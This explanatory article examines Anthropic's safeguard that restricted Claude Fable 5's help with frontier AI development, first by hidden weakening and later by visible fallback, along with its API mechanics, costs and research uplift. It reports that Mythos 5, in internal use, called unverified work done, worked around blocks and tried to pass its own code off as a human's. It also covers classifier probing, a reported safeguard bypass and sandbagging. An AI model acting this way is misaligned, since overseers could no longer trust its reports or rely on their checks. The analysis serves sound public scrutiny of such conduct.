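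Mowshowitz did not believe the null result on distress. He thought it very obvious that such a safeguard would distress Claude and suggested that Anthropic had failed to notice. He offered no measurement of his own but pointed to a possible weakness in the probes. In other tests, their readings became more positive when a question was introduced as coming from Anthropic's welfare team. Mowshowitz suspected that training had taught the model to show positive emotions when it recognises a test, though he also considered the more innocent explanation that the introduction ruled out a distressed user. Anthropic is also cautious about the probes, because they respond to the surface wording of a text as well. The null result is therefore some evidence that the launched version was milder than the prototypes, but not strong evidence that it had no effect on the model.

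Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them, both manually and with automated interviewers. Mythos 5 raised various concerns. Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by launch, but does not list them or explain how. In separate interviews about its general situation, Mythos 5 asked for welfare checks on changes made to its internals while it is running, and gave the changes to Fable 5 as an example.

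Similar preferences had appeared in earlier models. In tests for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic asked five models to choose between a change that might benefit the model and a small benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours of work. On average, the models chose to avoid steering and manipulation of their internals 87% of the time, but their choices shifted considerably with the wording of the question, so the exact figure means little. Mythos 5 accepted steering for safety and research but worried about broader uses. A commercial restriction that Anthropic justified on safety grounds falls somewhere between those two kinds of use.

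Mythos 5 preferred the visible version, which passes the request to another model without changing its own internals. It still had some concerns about that version, and Anthropic does not expect to resolve them fully.

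## Why Anthropic hid the safeguard and why it reversed

In the June 9 system card, Anthropic gave reasons for restricting help with frontier LLM development but not for hiding the restriction from users. It explained the secrecy a day later, in the ClaudeDevs announcement that ended it.

Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely. A visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A developer can aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let Anthropic ship sooner "with very few false positives", according to the text that Willison (2026) copied. Anthropic now called this the wrong tradeoff but did not withdraw any of the reasoning behind it.

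### What a visible notice gives away

An attacker who sees a refusal learns which attempt failed and can adjust the next one. Mowshowitz compares the notice to an oracle that anyone can ask what the classifier will flag. If the classifier covers only the clearest cases, a determined user will soon find a request just outside its coverage. The developer therefore needs a wide safety margin, like the one Anthropic set for cybersecurity.

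This is a real problem. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers write, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had recently defeated Anthropic's classifiers with a method that relies on such feedback.

A wide margin also measurably disrupts ordinary coding. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials, after which Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5. Some of those tasks may have involved security work, but a fallback in about a fifth of trials is a lot for a general test. An equally broad classifier for AI development would have mainly affected machine-learning engineers and researchers, who probably use Claude more than most customers.

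Anthropic's point about false positives is therefore credible. Its point about time is weaker, because it promised a visible version within the same week. It could move that fast because it accepted more false positives. It had already accepted them in the other three categories. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it had tuned those safeguards conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly". It could have met the same deadline with a broad, visible safeguard for AI development, so secrecy reduced false positives but probably saved little time.

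### Why cybersecurity and biology had visible safeguards

If hidden weakening is harder to get around, one might have expected Anthropic to use it where a breach would do the most damage. The LessWrong author raises this puzzle in a footnote and suggests that Fable 5 could have pretended to search a program for flaws while reporting only very basic ones. In Interconnects, Lambert asked why Anthropic did not just use a classifier for AI research requests, as it did for the others. The inconsistency confused him so much that he came to doubt Anthropic's safety policies in general.

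Anthropic did not address the difference directly, but its explanation suggests that the other classifiers were further along. The company had long blocked questions about biological weapons, and it had spent months preparing the cybersecurity safeguards and having outsiders attack them. It had no comparable experience restricting requests about AI development. That would explain why it lacked a precise and robust classifier for the new category, but not why it ruled out an imprecise one.

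Other reasons are possible, though Anthropic gave none of them. A weakened answer still provides some help, and with a dangerous pathogen even that may be too much. Anthropic's stated worry about AI development is the pace of progress, so weakened answers serve its purpose if they slow the work, even if they stop nobody.

A hidden mistake could also be more harmful in cybersecurity. Suppose the safeguard wrongly flagged an engineer checking a hospital's software, and Fable 5 quietly reported only the trivial flaws. The engineer would leave the serious ones unfixed, believing the system was safe. With a visible fallback, the engineer would at least know to look further.

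Outsiders can also test a visible safeguard more easily. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty could tell when they had failed, so 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is meaningful evidence. In a similar contest against the hidden version, Anthropic would have had to tell participants when the safeguard was on.

These reasons suggest that Anthropic used hidden weakening for a category it considered less dangerous, which fits its admission that it was uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development are. They also suggest that Anthropic did not consider secrecy the stronger protection.

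### Whether a well-funded rival would notice

Anthropic wrote in the card that enforcing its terms through the safeguard would avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". One commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argued that secrecy would not fool such actors. The commenter wrote that China would spend a few hours learning to recognise the weakened answers and then treat them like refusals, while ordinary users would stay deceived because they lack the resources and expertise to find out.

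Another commenter questioned whether a rival could detect the weakened work so easily, since a rival who had never seen Fable 5's full-strength work on these requests would have nothing to compare it with. The first commenter answered that withholding the full-strength answers achieves little unless they are much better, in which case a rival can find that out.

Another reply found a gap in the dilemma. Perhaps Fable 5 produces a brilliant answer only occasionally and competent ones the rest of the time, and the safeguard removes only the brilliant ones. Suppose, to put an invented number on this, that 5% of full-strength answers are brilliant. The chance of seeing none in n answers is

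0.95ⁿ

which first falls below 5% at n = 59. A rival would need about 59 answers, each judged by an expert, to be fairly sure that the safeguard was on. With a visible notice, one answer is enough. The reply added that many suspicious requests might form a pattern that Anthropic could recognise. The first commenter objected that honest users would also repeat their requests to get the best of several answers, so a rival would be hard to pick out among them.

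When the rival is a large laboratory, the sceptic has the better argument. Judging 59 answers is a serious burden for a hobbyist, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to do it many times. Secrecy would have had some value, because it would have slowed such a company down and made each attempt more expensive, but it probably would not have hidden the safeguard for long. Anthropic had also announced the safeguard in the system card, so rivals knew to look for it.

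Some commenters wondered why Anthropic had announced the safeguard at all, since a weakened answer is so hard to detect. One speculated that full secrecy would have alienated some of Anthropic's own researchers, and that a leak would have hurt its reputation far more than an admission. Another speculated that Anthropic wanted to encourage OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do the same with their next models.

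### What secrecy cost honest users

Ready listed the possible causes of a bad answer: the model may be confused, the user may have given it poor context, the problem may have no solution, or a hidden policy may have weakened the reply. The right next step, such as adding context or trying another model, depends on the cause, so the user must first work out what went wrong. Ready called this a supply chain risk for businesses, because a company cannot rely on a tool whose help may be weakened without notice.

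How suspicious a user should have been depends on the user's work. Suppose that Fable 5 normally gives a bad answer 20% of the time, and 40% of the time when the safeguard weakens it. Take the lower of the two shares estimated earlier for an affected organisation, 1.5% of requests. The probability that the safeguard was on when a bad answer arrived is

(0.015 × 0.4) ÷ (0.015 × 0.4 + 0.985 × 0.2) ≈ 3%

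For an organisation with 30% of its requests affected, the same calculation gives about 46%. The first user should nearly always look for an ordinary cause, while the organisation should suspect the safeguard about half the time. But Anthropic had not published a threshold for frontier work, so many users could not tell which case was closer to their own.

Mowshowitz considers this uncertainty a bigger problem than the weakened answers themselves. He argues that a visible fallback in 0.3% of cases, ten times Anthropic's estimate, would be less disruptive than people worrying about 3% of their queries. His figures are illustrative, but some evidence of such worry appeared within a day of the release. The LessWrong author asked many friends who do safety research, and almost none could work out whether the safeguard would apply to their projects, which made them extremely hesitant to use Fable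 5. This evidence comes from one person's friends rather than a survey, though they share many of Anthropic's concerns.

The secrecy also interfered with independent measurement. Understanding AI reports that critics feared academic researchers would no longer be able to benchmark the model. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that if outsiders got a lower score than Anthropic had published, the company could always reply that the safeguard had been active.

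According to the LessWrong author, users' complaints about false positives had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise, and the hidden safeguard would have removed that feedback and much of the incentive to improve. One commenter described a case after the change in which Opus 4.8 took over while Fable 5 was checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have detected the switch without the notice.

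Anthropic would still have had some information. It keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, it keeps material flagged as a policy violation for up to two years. Staff could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests, but a reviewer may not know what a piece of training code is for, whereas the user does.

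The LessWrong author also feared that the safeguard could expand without anyone outside Anthropic noticing. Users might see the model get worse at some kinds of work but not know whether a policy or an ordinary defect was responsible. Users had recent grounds for suspicion. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls that earlier in the year Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it perform worse. Independent audits of what the safeguard targeted could have addressed much of this concern, but they would not have helped a user decide whether to trust a particular answer.

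The hidden version also troubled safety researchers because it looked like sandbagging, their term for a model deliberately performing below its ability. They test for sandbagging because a model that does it could look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently in use. Anthropic devotes a section of the same system card to possible sandbagging by Mythos 5. The LessWrong author argues that the hidden version would look much the same as sandbagging to a user. The author does not accuse Anthropic of being misaligned with humanity, but calls the precedent dangerous and expects it to teach people to second-guess their AI tools. Willison (2026) believed that Anthropic had never before announced a silent intervention of this kind.

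Mowshowitz thinks that some critics exaggerated how new the hidden safeguard was. Every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, for example to keep a model from writing sexual or violent material, so he sees the dispute as one of degree. Training does leave many invisible limits, but they generally apply to everyone who uses the model, and outsiders can measure them by testing it. Anthropic switched the hidden safeguard on for particular requests, so two engineers with similar problems could have received answers of different quality without either finding out.

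### From the system card to the apology

The protest began within hours of the release on Tuesday, June 9. Ready and Lambert published criticisms that day. Goldman reports that the critics included open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed approach, former Anthropic employees, and safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

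As of June 10, the LessWrong author had seen no Anthropic staff defend the policy in public. The author found this strange because the company is known for open internal debate, and assumed that employees had argued fiercely about the safeguard before launch.

Later that day, Anthropic told Wired that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the company said. It gave Fortune almost the same apology and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The ClaudeDevs post was similar but also explained why Anthropic had chosen secrecy. Understanding AI reported that the announcement came late in the evening. Goldman's Fortune article is timestamped 1:43 p.m., so Fortune probably added the reversal to a story that was already online.

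Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and listed the changes in a changelog, with a link to the ClaudeDevs post. It rewrote the description of the safeguard in Section 1.5 and marked the concerns about model welfare as applying to the earlier version. It also deleted the word "further" from a passage on alignment risk, because the safeguard no longer differed in kind from Fable 5's other safeguards.

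The changelog doesn't list everything Anthropic removed. The original Section 1.5 said the company was acting "in light of the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic dropped that phrase from the new version, but the changelog mentions only an updated description. Anthropic may simply have been shortening the text, since it kept its concern about the overall pace of AI development.

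After the reversal, Anthropic would tell users when the safeguard acted and pass their requests to Opus 4.8 instead of weakening Fable 5's answers. It kept the restriction and apologised only for the secrecy. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended the restriction by citing its terms of service and national security. For example, it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. The article mistakenly says that the hidden version switched users to a less capable model, which is how the replacement works.

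The technical argument for secrecy was as good on June 10 as on June 9, but Anthropic seems to have changed its estimate of the downsides. Mowshowitz believes the company had tried to affect as few users as possible and had not realised that secrecy would worry far more people than the safeguard affected. He graded the reversal "A+" because Anthropic made it within 48 hours and did not first try to defend the mistake in public. He gave the explanation a "B-" because, although he accepted the reasoning as genuine, he wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility and explain how the error had happened.

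In a note added to his article on June 11, Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. The same day, Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy and wrote that it would be much better if Anthropic dropped this category of refusals entirely.

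## How the visible version works

Under the visible version, Fable 5 doesn't answer a flagged request. What happens instead depends on whether the user is using one of Anthropic's apps or the API.

### In the apps

If the engineer with the stalled training run sends the logs to Fable 5 in the web app or Claude Code and a classifier flags the request, the app reruns it on an Opus model. The engineer sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.

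The conversation then stays on Opus, even for a request to correct the spelling in a report, until the engineer switches back by hand. The switch may not last, because the classifiers read the whole conversation and the flagged request is still in it. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before trying again.

Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either reword the request for Fable 5 or send it to a weaker model. This helps with a complaint one user made under the ClaudeDevs announcement. The user said that people who wanted an answer from Opus would have asked Opus, and that they now had to stop it, change the model back and retry.

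In the revised system card, Anthropic promised fallback to the most recent Opus model, which in June was Opus 4.8. Biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The help article doesn't list a model for frontier LLM requests, so users have to check the label to see which model answered.

### In the API

The API does not switch models unless the developer has asked it to. It blocks the request and returns a refusal. This is a shortened version of the example in Anthropic's documentation, with the category changed from "cyber" to "frontier_llm" and the explanation left out:

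```json
{
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "type": "refusal",
    "category": "frontier_llm",
    "explanation": "..."
  },
  "usage": { "input_tokens": 412, "output_tokens": 0 }
}
```

The response arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so monitoring software that looks only for error codes will miss it. The developer may notice only that some answers are blank.

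- `content` normally holds the answer. Here it is empty.
- `stop_reason` gives the reason the model stopped. "Refusal" means that it declined the request.
- `category` identifies the restricted area. It can be null, if the refusal fits none of the named categories.
- `explanation` is a sentence for people to read. Anthropic may change the wording, so software should not depend on it.
- `usage` counts tokens. In this example the request had 412 and the model wrote none.

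The "frontier_llm" category did not exist on launch day. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, listed only "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction" (attempts to make the model write out its private reasoning). The hidden version needed no category because it never refused anything. By mid-June, Anthropic had added "frontier_llm" to the documentation.

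### Automatic fallback for developers

Developers who want an answer instead of a refusal can add a `fallbacks` setting to the request. In June they had to name the replacement model. Now they can name up to three or write "default" to let Anthropic choose according to the category. If a classifier flags the request, the API passes it to the replacement and returns a single response. The `model` field shows which model answered, and a marker in the content shows where the switch happened.

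The fallback setting applies to one request at a time, so developers can easily misconfigure software that runs several agents. An agent working on a training system might start one subagent to read the logs and another to rewrite the network code. If the developer set a fallback only for the main agent, the second subagent could be flagged and return nothing while the rest of the job carried on. According to Bricken and colleagues, if fallback is set for every agent, only the flagged subagent moves to Opus and the others stay on Fable 5.

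A classifier can also act halfway through an answer. If the software is streaming the text (showing it as the model writes), Opus continues from what Fable 5 has already written. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and Opus writes the answer from the beginning.

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests in the conversation straight to the model that took over, as long as they include the fallback setting. This saves customers from paying for a refusal on every turn, but one false positive can keep a developer from using Fable 5 in that conversation for about an hour.

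On those later turns the response contains no switch marker, because no model has declined anything. The developer can still find out from the `model` field or the usage record. ClaudeDevs promised users that "You will see this every time it happens", which is true of Anthropic's own apps, but people using another company's product see a notice only if that company chose to build one.

The `model` field solved a problem for people who test models, because they could now filter their results by which model had answered each prompt, as one user pointed out under the ClaudeDevs post.

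### Why more harmless requests are caught

Making the safeguard visible leads to more false positives, as ClaudeDevs warned it would. For example, the classifier might score each request from 0 to 100 and block everything above 80. (These numbers are invented, because Anthropic has not published its scoring.) A rival laboratory asks for help with a very large training run, and the request scores 90. Under the hidden version, the rival gets a mediocre answer and may not know that rewording would help. Under the visible version, it sees the notice, removes the number of chips and the size of the model from its request, and tries again until the score drops to 70. Anthropic can catch the reworded request by lowering the limit to 65, but that also blocks a student's request about a small training run, which scored 75 and used to get through.

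The other way to catch the rival is to train a classifier to tell the two requests apart. Anthropic says it did this for biology by first rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should block, spelling out the harmless uses in detail, and asking experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still caught dangerous requests. The work took several weeks and led to the looser biology safeguards of August.

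Anthropic has announced no comparable update for frontier LLM development. Its description of the category for ordinary users did become narrower, as described earlier, but that may reflect either a change in the classifier or just a clearer description of the same one. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes, but the *Claude Fable 5.2* product page mentions no such programme for AI researchers.

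### Reported false positives

The clearest report from machine-learning work comes from a commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, who lost access to Fable 5 while using it to check and try to fix the mathematics in a published paper. That is far from building a training cluster, so the flag looks like a mistake. However, this is only one case, and the commenter didn't say which category the flag fell under.

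Other complaints are easy to confuse with this one. In the same thread, a user who asked for help with a debugging tool was told that the request violated the cybersecurity rules. The user opened a new chat and explained what had happened, and Fable 5 then helped build the tool and found many bugs in a 200,000-line project. As the notice made clear, the cybersecurity classifier had flagged the first request, and this was a false positive. The "What is protein?" case fell under the biology rules.

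The cybersecurity classifier also became stricter over the summer. Anthropic warned on June 30 that a new version would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An engineer debugging training code may therefore trigger the cybersecurity classifier more often than the one for frontier LLM development. In the API, the `category` field shows which classifier was triggered.

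Anthropic has not published a false positive rate for "frontier_llm". It states in its help article that, as of September 2026, the rates were lower for "frontier_llm", biology and distillation than for the other categories. That comparison doesn't give the actual rate, so a machine-learning engineer still has little idea how often to expect a wrong flag.

### Who pays for a refusal

In June, if a request was refused before the model had written anything, Anthropic did not charge for the input tokens or count the request against the customer's rate limit, which caps how much a customer can send in a given time.

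Anthropic later began charging for refusals that come before any output in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development, at the normal price of the model that declined. These refusals remain free in cybersecurity, but they count against the rate limit in every category. Anthropic says it made the change to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it chose the three categories because its false positive rates were lowest there.

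Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens. If an engineer sends 200,000 tokens of code and logs and the classifier flags them, the refusal costs

200,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2

With fallback on, the engineer also pays for the Opus answer. Someone probing the classifier can use much shorter prompts. At 412 tokens each, as in Anthropic's example, 10,000 refused attempts would cost about $41. That price alone would do little to deter a well-funded rival, and the rate limit is probably a bigger obstacle. An honest user with a large codebase pays nearly 500 times as much per refusal as the prober does.

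In every category, if the classifier acts after Fable 5 has started to answer, the customer pays for the input and whatever the model has already written.

Anthropic refunds one cost of switching models through a credit. Claude can store (cache) its processing of a long conversation, which makes the next turn cheaper. Another model usually can't use that cache, so switching to Opus would normally mean paying to process and store the whole conversation again. Bricken and colleagues put the normal charge at 1.25 or 2 times the standard input price, depending on how long the cache lasts. With the credit, the customer pays a tenth of the standard price. The API applies the credit automatically when it handles the fallback, but developers who write their own retry code have to claim it.

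### The suspension in June

Anthropic turned Fable 5 off shortly after the visible version started. ClaudeDevs announced the change in the early hours of June 11, US Eastern time, and said it would begin that week. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, less than 40 hours later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

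The order was unrelated to the safeguard on AI development. Anthropic traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same things, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This is the classifier that flags ordinary debugging more often.

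The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's apps and API on July 1. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. Anthropic's announcement of the return covered changes to the cybersecurity safeguards but did not mention the safeguard on frontier LLM development, which remained in place.

### Later models

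Anthropic has carried the safeguard over to some of its newer models but not all of them.

| Model | Does the safeguard apply? | Where flagged requests go |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | Yes | Opus 4.8 at launch |
| Opus 5 (July) | No | Not applicable |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Yes | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 (by November) | Yes, for a small set of tasks | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

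The entries for the two Opus models come from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Opus 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity and distillation but does not switch to another model for questions about frontier LLM development. Since July, therefore, an engineer whose request Fable 5 declines has been able to take it to Opus 5, although the terms of service still forbid using Opus 5 to build a competing model. Anthropic says it sets safeguards according to what each model can do. Presumably it judged that Opus 5 would not speed up other developers enough to need this safeguard, but it gave that kind of explanation only for biology.

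Opus 5.5 was the first model below the Mythos class to which Anthropic applied the restriction. Anthropic gives kernel development for certain accelerators as an example of restricted work, and expects no effect on the vast majority of AI development and research. The safeguard now looks more like a standing policy for models above some level of ability, which Anthropic hasn't published, than a special condition for releasing Fable 5.

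The evidence for Fable 5.1 is the help article, where Anthropic lists frontier LLM development among the subjects that cause a fallback on both Fable models. Readers of the September system card's summary could easily miss this, because Anthropic again gave only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields.

It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 has the safeguard. On its product page, Anthropic describes safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology, and promotes the model for machine-learning research, including ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. Neither fact rules out the safeguard, because the launch post for Fable 5 also omitted it, and a narrow restriction on training infrastructure would still allow most machine-learning research. The API documentation doesn't resolve the question either. In late November, Anthropic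 had not yet added Fable 5.2 to its list of models with classifiers, even though the product page shows that the model has them.

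## How much these models speed up AI research

An engineer whose request triggers the classifier can still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model. The safeguard can therefore slow another developer only by as much as Fable 5 would have sped that developer up beyond the next best model. Researchers call this extra help uplift. Many published figures instead measure the larger difference between working with a model and working without AI.

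### A test of training speed

With every new model, Anthropic repeats the small-model training test mentioned earlier. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it, the model rewrites the training code, runs it, times it and tries again. A faster version counts only if it passes the same correctness tests as the original. The score for one trial is

speedup = original training time ÷ fastest valid training time

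If the original code took 100 minutes and the model's best version takes two, the speedup is 50. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4.

While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the trials had run on virtual machines with different processors, so a model's score depended partly on which machine it got. In June the company reran the test on one fixed configuration, with about 30 trials for each model.

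| Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.81 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61 |

The correction was large for some models. Anthropic had originally published 42.42 for Mythos Preview, and *When AI builds itself* gives about 52. Given the spread among the three figures for Mythos Preview, the gap between it and Mythos 5 looks fairly small. The rise from about 4 to about 70 in roughly a year is far too big to be an error of this kind.

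Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In its transcripts, it typically stopped after one round of follow-up optimisation and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so it seems to have much of the skill but to use it less consistently.

Anthropic also tests how much the model can speed up a kernel, a small, chip-specific program. The company later named kernels among the restricted subjects. Mythos 5's best result was a 431-fold speedup, compared with 372-fold for Opus 4.7. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work. Mythos 5 fell short of the human benchmark only in a test of writing a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. It passed 85.3% of the complex checks, and Anthropic equates 90% with 40 hours of human work.

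### What a user loses on fallback

The training test gives the most direct comparison between Fable 5's underlying model and the model that replaced it at launch:

69.61 ÷ 32.64 ≈ 2.1

Code that originally took 100 minutes to run would take about 1.4 minutes after Mythos 5 had worked on it and about 3.1 minutes after Opus 4.8 had. A user might narrow this gap by telling Opus 4.8 to keep going. If that brought it up to Opus 4.7's average, the ratio between the two models' times would fall to about 1.4. Anthropic has not published a test of this.

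The Terminal-Bench scores described earlier allow a second estimate. Fable 5 scored 3.7 percentage points less than Mythos 5, and a safety refusal handed the task to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. If the two versions did equally well in the other trials, then the success rate in the interrupted trials fell by

3.7 ÷ 0.209 ≈ 18 percentage points

This figure is rough because ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the 3.7 points. The interruptions also probably came from the cybersecurity classifier rather than the one for AI development. But the replacement model was the same, and the tasks were closer to everyday engineering than the training test is.

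A user could also switch to another company's model. According to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58.6% and so failed about twice as often. The same article puts Fable 5 only two points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on an index that combines many benchmarks. Fable 5's lead looks modest on general measures and much larger on long engineering tasks, as it did in Artificial Analysis's comparison with Opus 4.8.

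Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. Code that can run 70 times faster was very slow to begin with. A laboratory that already gets 40% of its chips' theoretical maximum performance could gain at most a factor of 2.5 by using the chips better.

Small gains still matter at that scale. Cutting 5% from the earlier example of an 80-day run on 16,000 chips would free the whole cluster for four days. The test can't show whether Fable 5 would find that last 5% where Opus 4.8 would not, because the easy improvements would already have been made.

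### How the models do in real research

In everyday work, there is no single number to improve, and the model has to judge whether it has succeeded. Anthropic reviewed 886 cases of its staff using a nearly final version of Mythos 5 in their daily work. It used Claude to search the transcripts for clear mistakes, especially ones a competent employee wouldn't make, and grouped the mistakes it found.

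| Type of failure | Cases out of 886 |
|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

These five groups add up to 73 cases, about 8% of the sample if none overlap. Anthropic published only the groups it drew examples from, so the total rate of mistakes may be higher.

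In one example, the model was monitoring a software release and reported no sign of errors. It had searched for one type of error while 77,000 of another type accumulated under a different name. After the problem was discovered, the model undercounted the affected requests by a factor of about 20. In another example, code written by an AI agent needed a second approval, so the model tried to record its own code as a human's work, but a permission check stopped it.

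Mistakes like these matter more on a large training run than in a short coding task. If the model wrongly reports that a run on 16,000 chips is healthy, the lab may lose days of computing before anyone checks. So an experienced engineer has to supervise the work, which limits how much time the model saves.

The models' successes can also be impressive, including in the kind of work that the safeguard covers. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days, but does not say which Claude model did it. If it was an Opus model, the engineer with the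 stalled training run might lose little by falling back to one.

Choosing what to investigate is harder for the models than carrying out an investigation. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

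Two larger projects had better results. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. However, people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In the launch post, Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being a hundredth of the size. Anthropic had not yet published the details.

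METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Anthropic reproduces METR's findings in the system card. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. It sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

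METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also said that its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability, and that a more confident assessment would need more time and more information from Anthropic.

### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model can cross it in either of two ways:

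- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. The 886 reviewed uses support this conclusion, since a model that reports untested work as tested can't run a research programme alone.

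To judge the pace of progress, Anthropic relied partly on an index that combines many internal benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend. If AI were speeding up its own development, with each generation speeding up the next, Mythos 5 should have scored even further above that trend, but it was above by about the same amount.

This is useful evidence against a very large acceleration, but the index is too imprecise to detect a moderate one. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (95% confidence interval 157.3 to 165.4) and Mythos Preview scored 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8). The two models came out only two months apart. By September, Anthropic had recalculated the index with more data, and Mythos 5's score had fallen by 1.8 points, equal to three-quarters of the original 2.4-point gap between the models.

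Anthropic also used internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, only some of which it publishes, for competitive reasons. It found a meaningful acceleration, mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement, but one "well short of" a sustained doubling. Outsiders can't check that conclusion. It matters most for the threshold because recent models beat the human benchmarks on nearly all the automated tests, which therefore no longer help.

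### Whether Anthropic's two claims fit together

In the original system card, Anthropic justified the safeguard partly on the grounds that recent models can accelerate their own development. In the same card, Anthropic found no doubling of its own pace of progress. The justification linked to an article on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Willison followed the link and wrote that the justification felt "pretty science-fiction".

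The two claims are compatible, because a model can speed up research considerably without doubling its pace. METR researcher Kwa (2026) shows how with a calculation based on one of Anthropic's figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as before AI tools took over much of the writing. ("Merging" code means adding it to the company's shared codebase.)

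Kwa first estimates how much more a researcher achieves. Let M be the increase in code and β the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. A standard economic model gives the increase in a researcher's output, U, as

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

In this calculation, output grows much less than code does because the other half of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, gets no faster. The result barely changes if code and other work can substitute for each other somewhat more or less easily than the simple model assumes.

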